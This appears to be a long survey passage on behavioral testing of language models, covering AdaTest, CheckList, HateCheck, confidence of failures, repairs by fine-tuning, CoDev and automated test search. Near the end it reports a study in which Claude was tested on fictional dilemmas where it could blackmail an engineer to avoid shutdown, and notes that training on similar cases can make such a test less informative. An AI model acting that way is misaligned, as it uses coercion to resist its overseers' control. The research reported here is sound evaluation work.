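Park and colleagues had 71 students test a shopping assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half of the students started with each condition, so practice should not have favoured either. The AI help consisted of a proposer that suggested messages to send, a detector that flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third program that drafted the report. The tool was new, but its basic division of labour was the same as AdaTest's.

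The students found failures with 11 of 248 messages when they worked alone and with 51 of 310 when they had help. The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35, about half the students, found no failures with or without help.

The students found one failure for every 17 minutes of testing time with help and one for every 77 minutes without it. Both rates are far below those in the AdaTest studies. The assistant was a newer and more capable model, most of the students had never done such testing, and they also had to write reports. Still, the ratio between the two rates, about 4.6, is close to the fivefold gain that Ribeiro and Lundberg found with experts.

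Some of the gain may come from changes in what students judged to be failures. They decided for themselves what counted, and in the assisted condition they saw the detector's assessment. The detector flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, but students judged only 51 to be failures, so they did not accept all of its flags. On the flagged exchanges, however, their choice of failure category matched the detector's in 96% of cases. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits.

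Of the messages that students wrote themselves, 4.4% succeeded in the unassisted condition and 12.9% in the assisted condition. Students may have learned from the proposer's suggestions, or the detector may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the replies without knowing which condition each conversation came from.

### What failures per minute leaves out

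Failures per minute is easy to calculate and accounts for the tester's time, but it gives every failure the same weight. Participants in the AdaTest++ study counted it as a failure when the bot named eggs as the best breakfast food, which presents an opinion as a fact, and also when it said there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round, which is badly wrong.

CheckList's study also took severity into account. The sum of the severity ratings rose from 10.8 without help to 21.7 with the capability list and 23.7 with templates as well, so most of the gain again came from the list. But a fixed severity scale does not match every developer's priorities. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce and found that they disagreed about what to look at first. One began with the most common type of failure, another began with the most severe,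 and a third gave priority to privacy, fairness and policy problems, however rare they were.

A high rate can also come from repetition. Suppose one tester finds 24 failures in half an hour, all sums that a bot gets wrong, while another finds six in the same time, on six unrelated subjects. The first tester's rate is four times as high, but the second has given the developers more to investigate. Removing near-duplicates, as Ribeiro and Lundberg did, only partly solves this, because differently worded failures can have the same cause. In the studies by Yang and colleagues, people using Weaver identified a wider range of concepts worth testing, which a failure rate also doesn't measure.

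A failure rate also doesn't show how many failures the testers missed. Researchers who study ordinary software can measure this by planting known defects in a program. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 31 master's students had an hour to write tests for a Java program with planted defects, using a language model for help. They wrote more tests and detected a larger share of the defects than people who had tested by hand in an earlier study. The comparison is imperfect because students could withhold their results, and the weaker ones may have done so. Still, a share of known defects is more informative than a count of failures, because it also shows how many were missed.

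Nobody has a full list of a language model's defects, but comparing the results of testers who work separately can give a rough idea of how many they have missed. If the testers keep finding the same problems, few easily found ones may be left. The six practitioners who used AdaTest++ created 27 topics of their own across the two tasks, and only two overlapped, so a seventh practitioner would probably have found something new. A large overlap would be harder to interpret, because testers who share a proposer may find the same failures as a result of receiving similar suggestions.

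## How confident models are when they fail these tests

Held-out accuracy gives little sign of the failures that testers find with CheckList and AdaTest, but the model may not be confident when it makes these errors. If a sentiment classifier labels "The food is not poor." as negative with a probability of 0.55, a rule that defers low-confidence predictions will catch the error, but at 0.97 the error will get through. Both errors count equally toward the failure rate, which is often the only result that studies of behavioral tests report.

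### What CheckList's thresholds imply

Ribeiro and colleagues published failure rates without the probabilities behind them. For BERT and RoBERTa, readers can still work out a minimum probability for some failures, because the researchers counted any probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. A sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." should be positive or neutral, so a model fails only if it gives "negative" a probability of at least 2/3. BERT did this on 84.8% of such sentences. A probability of 2/3 shows more than indecision, but it is well below the 0.9 or 0.95 that a deferral rule might require, and the published results don't show how many errors were above either level.

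The neutral band can also turn an undecided answer into a failure. "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." should be labeled negative, so a model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.4 fails, even though it gives "negative" 0.6. There were probably few such cases, because BERT rarely produced middling probabilities even for neutral sentences. It failed on 94.6% of sentences like "The company is Australian.", which means it gave one of its two labels a probability of at least 2/3 each time it failed. These errors look fairly confident, but they partly reflect the missing neutral label, since BERT was not trained to give such sentences a probability near 0.5.

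The rule for invariance tests, a new label plus a shift of more than 0.1, reveals just as little about confidence, as these invented cases show:

| Probability of "positive" before and after | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, then 0.70 | stays positive | pass |
| 0.70, then 0.62 | positive to neutral | pass |
| 0.70, then 0.55 | positive to neutral | fail |
| 0.98, then 0.03 | positive to negative | fail |

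For these two models, the 0.1 threshold only excludes small shifts into or out of neutral. A switch between positive and negative crosses the whole neutral band, so it moves the probability of "positive" by at least 1/3. The test counts both failures in the table equally. But if the original label was right, a rule that defers when the model's confidence is below 0.9 would catch the error at 0.55 and miss the one at 0.03, where the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.97.

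No study appears to have measured how well models' confidence matches their accuracy on CheckList's own tests. The tests are public, so anyone with access to a model's probabilities could measure this.

### How AdaTest selects for confidence

When AdaTest ranks proposals by the probability of the wrong answer, its search favours confident failures. In the session that took the probability of "positive" for negative sentences from 0 to 0.94, the tester was examining Microsoft's service, which also has a neutral label. A rule that defers below 0.9 would have had these effects:

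| Negative sentence | Probability of "positive" | Label | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 | negative or neutral | depends on the other two probabilities |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 | negative or neutral | defers, since no label can exceed 0.72 |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.6 | positive | defers |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 | positive | lets the error through |

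The service labelled two of these sentences positive, but only the sentence about eggs would have reached a user with that label. A stricter rule that defers below 0.95 would have stopped it too. Whether a failure counts as confident depends on the threshold the developer can accept.

This kind of ranking also makes the saved test cases a biased sample. Suppose the target model gets 100 proposals wrong, with its confidence spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its average confidence on these errors is 0.75, and a rule that defers when confidence is below 0.9 would miss 20 of them. A tester who reads only the top five will see an average of about 0.985 and may conclude that the model is almost always sure of its mistakes.

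Ribeiro and Lundberg write that Microsoft's service gave wrong labels with high confidence to sentences such as "I am a cancer survivor", but they don't give the probabilities. Their user studies count failures at any level of confidence. As with CheckList, no study appears to have measured what share of the failures found with AdaTest would get past a deferral rule.

### Stated confidence on HateCheck

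Models' confidence on HateCheck has been measured directly, though not in the original study. Röttger and colleagues converted Perspective's percentage score to a label at a 50% cutoff, so harmless text that scored 51% counted the same as harmless text that scored 99%.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave HateCheck's 3,728 cases to four recent language models in September 2026. They asked each model for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. The models' accuracies ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%, with hateful and harmless cases weighted equally.

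AUROC measures how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash, but 0.778 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. Given its accuracy, at least 90 of its wrong answers would pass a 0.9 threshold.

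A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold will work. If a model's stated confidence were 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one, its AUROC would be perfect, but a rule that defers answers below 0.9 would defer none of the wrong ones. Developers have to set the threshold separately for each model, using cases with known labels.

The clearest pattern in the errors also did not show up in the models' confidence. Hy4 Preview, the fourth model, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you." as harmless because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but it labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. Wang and Song found that average confidence in errors did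 not differ systematically between groups, so a confidence threshold would not close the gap. A tester can find the gap by changing only the group in a template.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Any model that writes text can state its confidence, but the quality of these statements varies enormously. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small on-device model that Apple offers developers, which does not expose its probabilities. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 but was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). About 68% of all its answers were both wrong and given a stated confidence of at least 80. The researchers also tried to detect confident errors from 15 visible features of the answers, such as length and hedging, and did barely better than chance.

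*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers one explanation. It found that the internal components that produce a model's stated confidence responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was true.

Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared small open models' stated confidence with the probabilities of their answers, using five versions of each prompt. On a hard multiple-choice exam, the five main models stated confidences 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. On easier tasks, including the film-review sentences of SST-2, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the probabilities, and sometimes better. Behavioral tests use easy sentences, so the exam results may exaggerate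 how overconfident models are on these tests. But behavioral tests also target patterns that a model handles badly, which average results on SST-2 would hide.

Developers who can see probabilities must still choose how to convert them into a confidence. Suppose a model gives 0.06 to "positive" as its first word, 0.002 to "negative", and nearly all the rest to words like "The". Its confidence in "positive" is 0.06 if they use the raw probability and 0.97 if they count only the two valid labels. This choice can reverse a conclusion. For Mistral-7B on SST-2 with one of the prompts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.891 using raw probabilities and 0.066 counting only the valid labels. A more basic problem with stated confidence is that the model may not state a number. With another prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the SST-2 sentences.

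### Confidence after a harmless change

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used a design much like an invariance test. They selected factual questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then added an introduction that should not affect the answer. In one version, the user asks in a childlike tone for help with a school project. For the questions that the model now got wrong, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment.

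Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With the childlike introduction, the instruction-trained version of Mistral gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9, so a rule that defers below 0.9 would miss those errors but catch the rest. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43% for errors on questions whose answers the models knew.

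Simhi and colleagues' other introduction is a less convincing test of invariance. It describes two students and says that the one answering is less clever and only needs to pass, so a model that answers wrongly might be playing that student. The two introductions still produced some of the same confident errors. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the questions that caused a confident error with either introduction did so with both, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors of the same size. These failures are therefore partly predictable, like those that template tests find.

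### Models that return only text

AdaTest's ranking works best when the target model returns a probability for each label. For a translation system that returns only text, every failure scores 1 and every pass scores 0, so AdaTest can't use tests that nearly failed to guide its search. It also can't put the most confident failures first, and a person who reads only the top of the list may miss them. AdaTest can instead run another classifier on the model's output, for example to check whether it is toxic. But that classifier's confidence measures how likely the output is to be toxic, not how likely the target model was to write it.

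Repeated sampling can replace some of the missing information. The program sends the same input ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and uses the share of wrong replies as the failure score. An input with seven wrong replies then ranks above one with three, which ranks above one with none. The scores are rough. If the true failure rate is 70%, the share measured over ten replies will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. They also require ten times as many calls to the target model, and they depend on the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A model that chooses between two one-word answers in a ratio of 70 to 30 at a temperature of 1 chooses them in a ratio of about 84 to 16 at 0.5, a common low setting.

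A tester knows the correct reply, so an input that produces the same wrong reply ten times gets the highest possible score. Once the model is in use, the inputs have no labels and a deferral rule can only rely on whether the replies agree, so the same ten wrong replies look like a reliable answer.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is still a better signal of correctness than many models' stated confidence. For Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues found that agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia questions and 0.789 on arithmetic problems, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for stated confidence. When they made the system abstain if samples disagreed, accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires more computation and produces fewer answers.

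But this method misses consistent errors almost by definition. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. They measured disagreement with semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and is high when the samples fall into many groups. It detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. Larger models in the same families made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. If that trend continues, this method will catch a shrinking share of errors. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so these results may not hold for the strongest current models.

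Training models to follow instructions may make semantic entropy less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-trained versions.

Rewording the input instead of repeating it doesn't reliably expose these errors either. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), Qwen3-8B sometimes answered a math problem incorrectly but responded very consistently to altered versions of it. On HateCheck, when Hy4 misjudged a sentence, it also tended to misjudge the same sentence with altered spelling.

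A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models often repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also trained a small detector on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the reader, the detector identified a smaller Qwen model's repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.874. This approach needs only the text of answers from the target model, but training the detector requires labelled examples.

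Comparing models' predictions will not catch errors that the models share. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four models got wrong, where independent errors would have produced about three. In 24 of them, the text abused an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." The models' definition of hate speech seems to be broader than HateCheck's, so we can't tell from their agreement whether these are errors.

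## Retesting after the failures are repaired

Once testers have collected a few dozen failures, the simplest repair is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on the failed test cases with their correct labels. The model will then usually handle those cases correctly. But many rules fit a few dozen similar sentences, and the model may have learned one that gives wrong answers elsewhere.

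### AdaTest's debugging loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg put AdaTest's testing loop inside a larger debugging loop. The developer fine-tunes the target model on the saved test cases, runs the testing loop again on the repaired model, adds any new failures to the training data, and repeats the process.

In their example, they fine-tuned a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on the test cases about race and immigration that had exposed failures in Microsoft's service. The repaired classifier no longer labelled neutral statements about immigrants as negative, but it now often labelled strongly negative sentences about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". None of the immigration test cases was supposed to be negative, so a rule like "immigration is never negative" fitted all of them. Another round of testing exposed this shortcut, and they removed it by training the classifier further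 on sentences labelled negative, such as "I am against all deportations".

A repair can also be too narrow. A model that handles every subtopic the testers found may still fail on sentences from a related one, such as "I have a work visa".

Fine-tuning on test cases also makes them unreliable as tests, since a model may pass a case it has trained on without having learned the general behavior. AdaTest's users can generate new cases with little effort, but developers who fine-tune on a template suite lose tests that took far more work to write.

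### What the repairs fixed and broke

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this loop with a single round of training on template sentences. They began with two RoBERTa models, one for detecting duplicate questions and one for sentiment, and measured the results with CheckList's tests. They counted a topic as failed if the model's failure rate on it exceeded 20%. The duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics, and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

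For each task, the researchers chose six topics with high failure rates. In the template condition, they fine-tuned the model on 50 CheckList examples per topic. In the AdaTest condition, they started from five examples and repeated the debugging loop until failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds per topic for duplicate questions, producing an average of 42 test cases, and about four rounds for sentiment, producing an average of 56. In both conditions, half of the training mixture came from the original training data, to keep the model from forgetting its task.

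In the vast majority of cases, training on AdaTest's data fixed the targeted topics and several others without breaking any. Training on the template data often made the model fail topics it had passed before. The table shows accuracy after training on all six topics. PAWS is a challenge set of question pairs made by scrambling words, and DynaSent is a challenge set for sentiment.

| Accuracy (%) | Before repair | After template data | After AdaTest data |
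|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, held-out | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, held-out | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The two repairs give similar held-out accuracy on duplicate questions, but their accuracy on PAWS differs by 21 points. Even the better PAWS result is poor, since random guessing would get about 50% on a task with two possible answers.

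The researchers also trained the model on thousands of labelled question pairs from Polyjuice, a program that rewrites sentences in ways that can change their meaning. This fixed two topics, broke one and lowered PAWS accuracy to 37.8%. Training on about 250 test cases from AdaTest fixed 11 topics and broke none.

AdaTest's advantage may come partly from its more varied sentences. But when the researchers used only the test cases from AdaTest's first round, the repairs also tended to cause failures on other topics, so retesting seems to matter too. For example, one duplicate-question topic pairs "How do I become more patient" with "How do I become less irritable". After training on such pairs, the model also treated becoming more of something and becoming more of its opposite as the same question, and it matched "more British" with "less American". CheckList's suite has no tests for exactly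 these errors. A person who wrote new templates after each repair might also have caught them, so the experiment is better evidence for retesting than for AdaTest in particular.

The team building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes had the same experience. One member spent about three hours on the debugging loop. The model had been missing tasks in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week". After a repair, the next round of testing showed that it now wrongly marked "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task.

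Ribeiro and Lundberg then collected and labelled two new datasets from sources the team had not used for training:

| F1 (out of 100) | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's own GPT-3 training examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest data | 77.3 | 76.5 |

After finding shortcuts in several rounds of the loop, the team concluded that its earlier GPT-3 examples had almost certainly taught the model shortcuts too. This is a single case, and some of the gain may be due to how much the person running the loop already knew about the model's weaknesses.

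### Training on whole test suites

A developer could also fine-tune a model on an entire published test suite. The model would then do well on that suite, but the developer would still need to know whether it had improved on behaviors the suite doesn't test.

In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT models on labelled tweets and then on part of HateCheck. Each time they left out one of its 29 tests, one of its seven protected groups, or one of 11 broader classes of tests, such as all those on negation. The models improved on the left-out tests and improved even more on the left-out groups, which are easier because the same templates produce sentences about every group. They did not improve on the left-out classes.

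The fine-tuned models also did worse on ordinary tweets. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with a space after every letter. Fine-tuning lowered the probability the model gave the correct label from 98% to 1%. Luz de Araujo and Roth picked this example because the change was so large, so it isn't typical.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, repeated the experiment with CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They combined ordinary accuracy $a$ and the average share of test cases passed $s$ in one score, the harmonic mean

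$$G = \frac{2as}{a + s}$$

which is low if either part is low. Solving this for $s$ gives the approximate pass rates below. In the last three rows, BERT first trained on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases.

| Share of test cases passed | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on tests | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| New cases from tests used in training | 97% | 97% | 97% |
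| Tests left out of training | 89% | 70% | 58% |
| Whole capabilities left out of training | 72% | 65% | 51% |

A developer who checked the repair only with new cases from the same tests would see a score of 97% on every task. On capabilities that the training left out, the sentiment model gained 11 points, the duplicate-question model gained almost nothing, and the reading model did somewhat worse than before.

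Training a model on one test can make it worse at a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. The templates are almost identical, so a model trained on one of these tests may learn to give every such pair the same label, which would make it fail the other test completely.

When the second stage of training used only test cases, the reading model's exact-match accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although it passed nearly all of the suite's minimum functionality tests. Some models trained this way answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. A model that always gives an empty answer passes every invariance test because its answer never changes. Adding ordinary data to the second stage kept the reading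 model's accuracy at 83.4%.

Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioral tests with the methods then available. Their models were versions of BERT, and larger models may generalise better from the same examples. But the gap in performance between familiar and left-out tests is a reason to keep some capabilities entirely out of any repair and use them as a check.

### Measuring what a repair breaks

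Developers often set aside some of the failures they have found and count how many the repaired model gets right. This count can't show whether the repair broke cases the original model got right, because it includes only cases that model got wrong.

Qi and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They used templates and existing image descriptions to generate pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. They then fine-tuned the model on 12,000 pairs it had failed, mixed with general training data. For a fairer comparison, one of the researchers also hand-labelled 747 ordinary pairs, chosen regardless of whether the model failed them.

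| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside failures, all types | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| Set-aside failures, negation | 15.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary pairs, all types | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary pairs, spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary pairs, negation | 88.7% | 79.7% |

The model passed 10% of the set-aside failures even before the repair because the researchers had slightly reworded the instructions since finding the failures.

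The repair helped with spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another. It also fixed most of the known negation failures, but it made the model worse at negation overall. The loss came entirely from negations about objects that were not in the picture, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. These made up only 6% of the negations in the repair data but half of those among the ordinary pairs.

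The set-aside failures also shared clues in their wording. Simple classifiers given the questions without the images got both answers right for 73.2% of these pairs. A model can therefore appear to have learned a skill when it has only learned the typical wording of the failed questions.

Wrong labels add to the problem. When one of the researchers checked 100 of the failures by hand, only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37, the stored label was wrong, and the other 18 were ambiguous. Qi and Wang had three other AI models check the labels before the main repair. When they skipped this check, accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 80.8%, below its level before the repair, and the model got only 4% of negations about absent objects right. The five benchmarks the researchers used during development did not reveal this shortcut.

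It is also unclear how much the search for failures contributed. In a single run, Qi and Wang trained the model on checked pairs chosen at random, most of which it had already handled correctly. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose to 92.0%, almost the same as after training on failures.

A partial remedy is to keep a regression set of cases that the model handled correctly before the repair. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which automates the repair of small language models, samples such cases across labels and makes this set 30% to 100% as large as the set of failures. In *Targeted Data Generation*, He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) check for harm before the repair. They estimate how much each difficult group of inputs would gain from new training data and how much that data might hurt the model overall, then repair only the most promising groups. Both approaches require examples of whatever the repair might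 break.

Training a model on cases like those in a test can also make the test less useful as a warning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined a test that puts Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered misbehavior from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the example answers included better ethical reasoning. But training on such cases did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, so a good result on the original test became less informative.

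The researchers got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations looked quite different from the test, so the improvement was better evidence that the model had learned something general. The model also did better on a broader assessment.

### CoDev's two models

AdaTest's users have to notice for themselves when a repair has damaged something outside the topic they are working on. Khani and Ribeiro designed CoDev to look for such damage systematically. They renamed the method CoAlign in the version published later in 2023, *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*.

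In CoDev, a user teaches the model a concept, which is a set of inputs and the right way to handle them. For example, mentioning a religion does not by itself express a sentiment. CoDev trains a local model for each concept, using only examples of that concept. It also trains a global model, the one the developers want to improve, on the original data and all the concepts. A local model needs few examples because it only has to be right about one concept.

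Khani and Ribeiro use a small calculation to show why the two models can disagree even when all their training data is correct. Suppose a model predicts a weighted sum of three features. Of all the weights that fit its examples, it learns those with the smallest sum of squares. The user's concept covers inputs whose first two features are equal.

- The local model sees the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with the right answer 2, and learns the weights $(1, 1, 0)$.
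- The original data contains the input $(0, 1, 1)$, also with the answer 2. The global model has to fit both examples and learns $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$.
- For the new input $(0, 0, 1)$, the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts $\tfrac{2}{3}$.

Both models fit their training data perfectly, and neither was trained on an input like the new one. If the user says the right answer is 0, the global model's weights become $(0, 2, 0)$ and the disagreement disappears. Comparing the two models reveals this input, which the user had no reason to think of beforehand.

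With text, the procedure works like this:

1. The user writes a few examples of the concept and labels them.
2. The program trains the local model on these examples. The global model has already trained on the original data and any earlier concepts.
3. The program prompts GPT-3 with examples of the concept, favouring those on which the two models disagree, and collects new proposals.
4. It selects some of the proposals, again favouring disagreement. The user rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
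5. After several batches, the program trains both models further with the new labels.
6. It returns to step 3 until a round adds no new examples.

Write $f(x)$ for the global model's prediction and $f_i(x)$ for the local model's prediction on concept $i$. The program chooses an example for the prompt, or a proposal for labelling, with a probability proportional to the difference:

$$P(x) \propto |f(x) - f_i(x)|$$

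In the invented case below, the concept covers sentences about immigration, and each model gives a probability that the sentence is negative.

| Proposal (invented numbers) | Right label | Global | Local | Difference | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a work visa" | neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 53% |
| "I am against all deportations" | negative | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
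| "My parents moved here in May" | neutral | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 7% |
| "The visa office lost my papers again" | negative | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0% |

The global model is wrong about the work visa sentence, and the local model is wrong about the deportation sentence, so labeling either one will improve one of the models. AdaTest's score depends on the target model's output and the behavior expected for the topic, while CoDev's also depends on what the user has taught the local model so far.

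Both models are wrong about the lost papers. Khani and Ribeiro call this false agreement, and the rule never selects such a sentence because the difference between the models is zero. To catch some of these errors, the program also samples sentences on which the models agree, but less often as confidence in the local model grows. This protection is therefore weakest near the end, when the user is deciding whether to stop.

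Adding another concept may also reveal false agreement. After each addition, the program compares the updated global model with the local models for all earlier concepts and requests labels only if new disagreements appear. If the global model and one local model share a shortcut, another concept's local model probably doesn't, and the resulting disagreement can reveal the shortcut.

### What CoDev found after AdaTest had finished

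Khani and Ribeiro tested CoDev on the six duplicate-question topics from the AdaTest experiment. They gave it all the test cases that AdaTest's users had saved before failures became hard to find. CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of failure in each topic, with many examples of each.

| Pair of questions | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| "How can I become a mysterious person?" / "How can I become someone with no mystery?" | duplicates |
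| "How can I become a blind person?" / the same question about becoming someone who can no longer see | not duplicates |
| "Is Joe Bennett a famous court case?" / "Is Joe Bennett a famous American court case?" | duplicates |

The first two are plain errors, though few people would ask the third pair of questions. Khani and Ribeiro did not have a new tester continue with AdaTest for the same length of time, so some of the additional failures may come from the extra effort rather than from CoDev's method. Either way, the topics still had failures.

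To measure interference, the researchers took pairs of topics that might conflict, both of which AdaTest had supposedly fixed. For each tool, they trained one model on the data for the original topic and another on the data for both topics. They then generated new sentences from the original topic and examined 50 on which the two models disagreed.

| Original topic and added topic | Result of adding the topic | AdaTest data | CoDev data |
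|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites; added words that change a question | Broken | 24 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| | Fixed | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Synonyms; "less" with one word, "more" with its opposite | Broken | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| | Fixed | 18 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

With AdaTest's data, adding the second topic was clearly harmful in the first pair and made no net difference in the other. With CoDev's data, it caused little net harm in the first pair and helped in the other.

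The researchers looked only at sentences on which the models disagreed and did not report how common those were, so these counts are not failure rates. If the two models disagreed on 2% of all sentences with AdaTest's data and on 7% with CoDev's, the first pair would have about the same number of broken sentences with either tool. The researchers also set aside invalid and unclear cases, so they gave verdicts on only 12 of CoDev's 50 sentences in the first pair, compared with 26 of AdaTest's.

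Another experiment started CoDev with ten misleading product reviews, in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. An accurate sentiment classifier supplied the labels in place of a person.

| Accuracy (%) | Reviews with the same bias | All reviews with either phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| After adding more biased reviews | 98.6 | 80.7 |
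| After CoDev | 94.9 | 94.5 |

A developer who tested only on reviews with the same bias would have chosen the worse model. CoDev did better because the disagreements led GPT-3 to write reviews that broke the pattern, such as praise for a skin product.

The disagreement rule may account for less of the gain than the new sentences do. Khani and Ribeiro replaced GPT-3 with a fixed collection of unlabelled examples and compared CoDev's rule with the older method of labelling the examples where a model's confidence is lowest. On two concepts about when one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 91.9% with CoDev's rule and 91.6% with the older method.

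### When to stop testing

Failures may remain after testers can no longer find them, because the result depends on who searched and which tool they used. In the AdaTest experiment, users stopped when failures became difficult to find, and CoDev then found more. CoDev stops when a round produces no new examples to add, so it too can stop while errors remain, either because false agreement hides them or because GPT-3 isn't writing the sentences that would expose them.

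Suppose a tester draws 100 random, valid test cases from a topic and the model passes them all. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would do this 37% of the time. With 95% confidence, the tester can say only that the failure rate is below about 3%:

$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Even this limit applies only to the kinds of sentence the tester drew from. If the proposer produces a construction once in 10,000 sentences, 100 proposals will miss it 99% of the time, however often real users write that way.

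AdaTest and CoDev steer towards likely failures, so when a search with either of them finds nothing, that is stronger evidence than 100 random passes that the kinds of failure they are good at finding are gone. But unlike random passes, an unsuccessful search can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, because the proposed tests aren't a random sample. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaves in any of their dilemmas, but they describe the 0% as a result on their current set of tests, not a guarantee of safety in all situations.

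After repairing failures, a developer can learn more by changing how they search for new ones than by continuing the same search. A different tester, a different model for proposing tests, or tests of a capability that no repair targeted may expose failures that another hundred proposals from the same loop would miss. Anyone who reports that no failures remain should therefore state who searched, which tools they used, and how many valid test cases they tried.

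## Generating tests without a person in the loop

In AdaTest, a person chooses the topics, rejects proposed tests with wrong expectations and decides which failures to pursue. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 automate these jobs. Automation works best when a program can check whether an answer is right, so the systems differ mostly in where they get this check, called the oracle.

### Searching a tree of questions

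*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a target model's failures without human help. The program first asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has found some failures. A proposer, usually GPT-5.2, then writes new questions based on earlier ones. The program stores the results in a tree, where each node contains a question the target model has answered, a reference answer and a verdict. A node's children are the questions that the proposer derived from it.

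ProbeLLM keeps two such trees. In the "Macro" tree, the proposer writes questions on new subjects. The program groups the existing questions by meaning, then prompts the proposer with one typical question from each group and an instruction to write something different from all of them. In the "Micro" tree, the proposer writes close variants of a single question, for example by swapping the names or properties in it. One failure on a new subject could be a fluke, and the variants help show whether it is part of a pattern.

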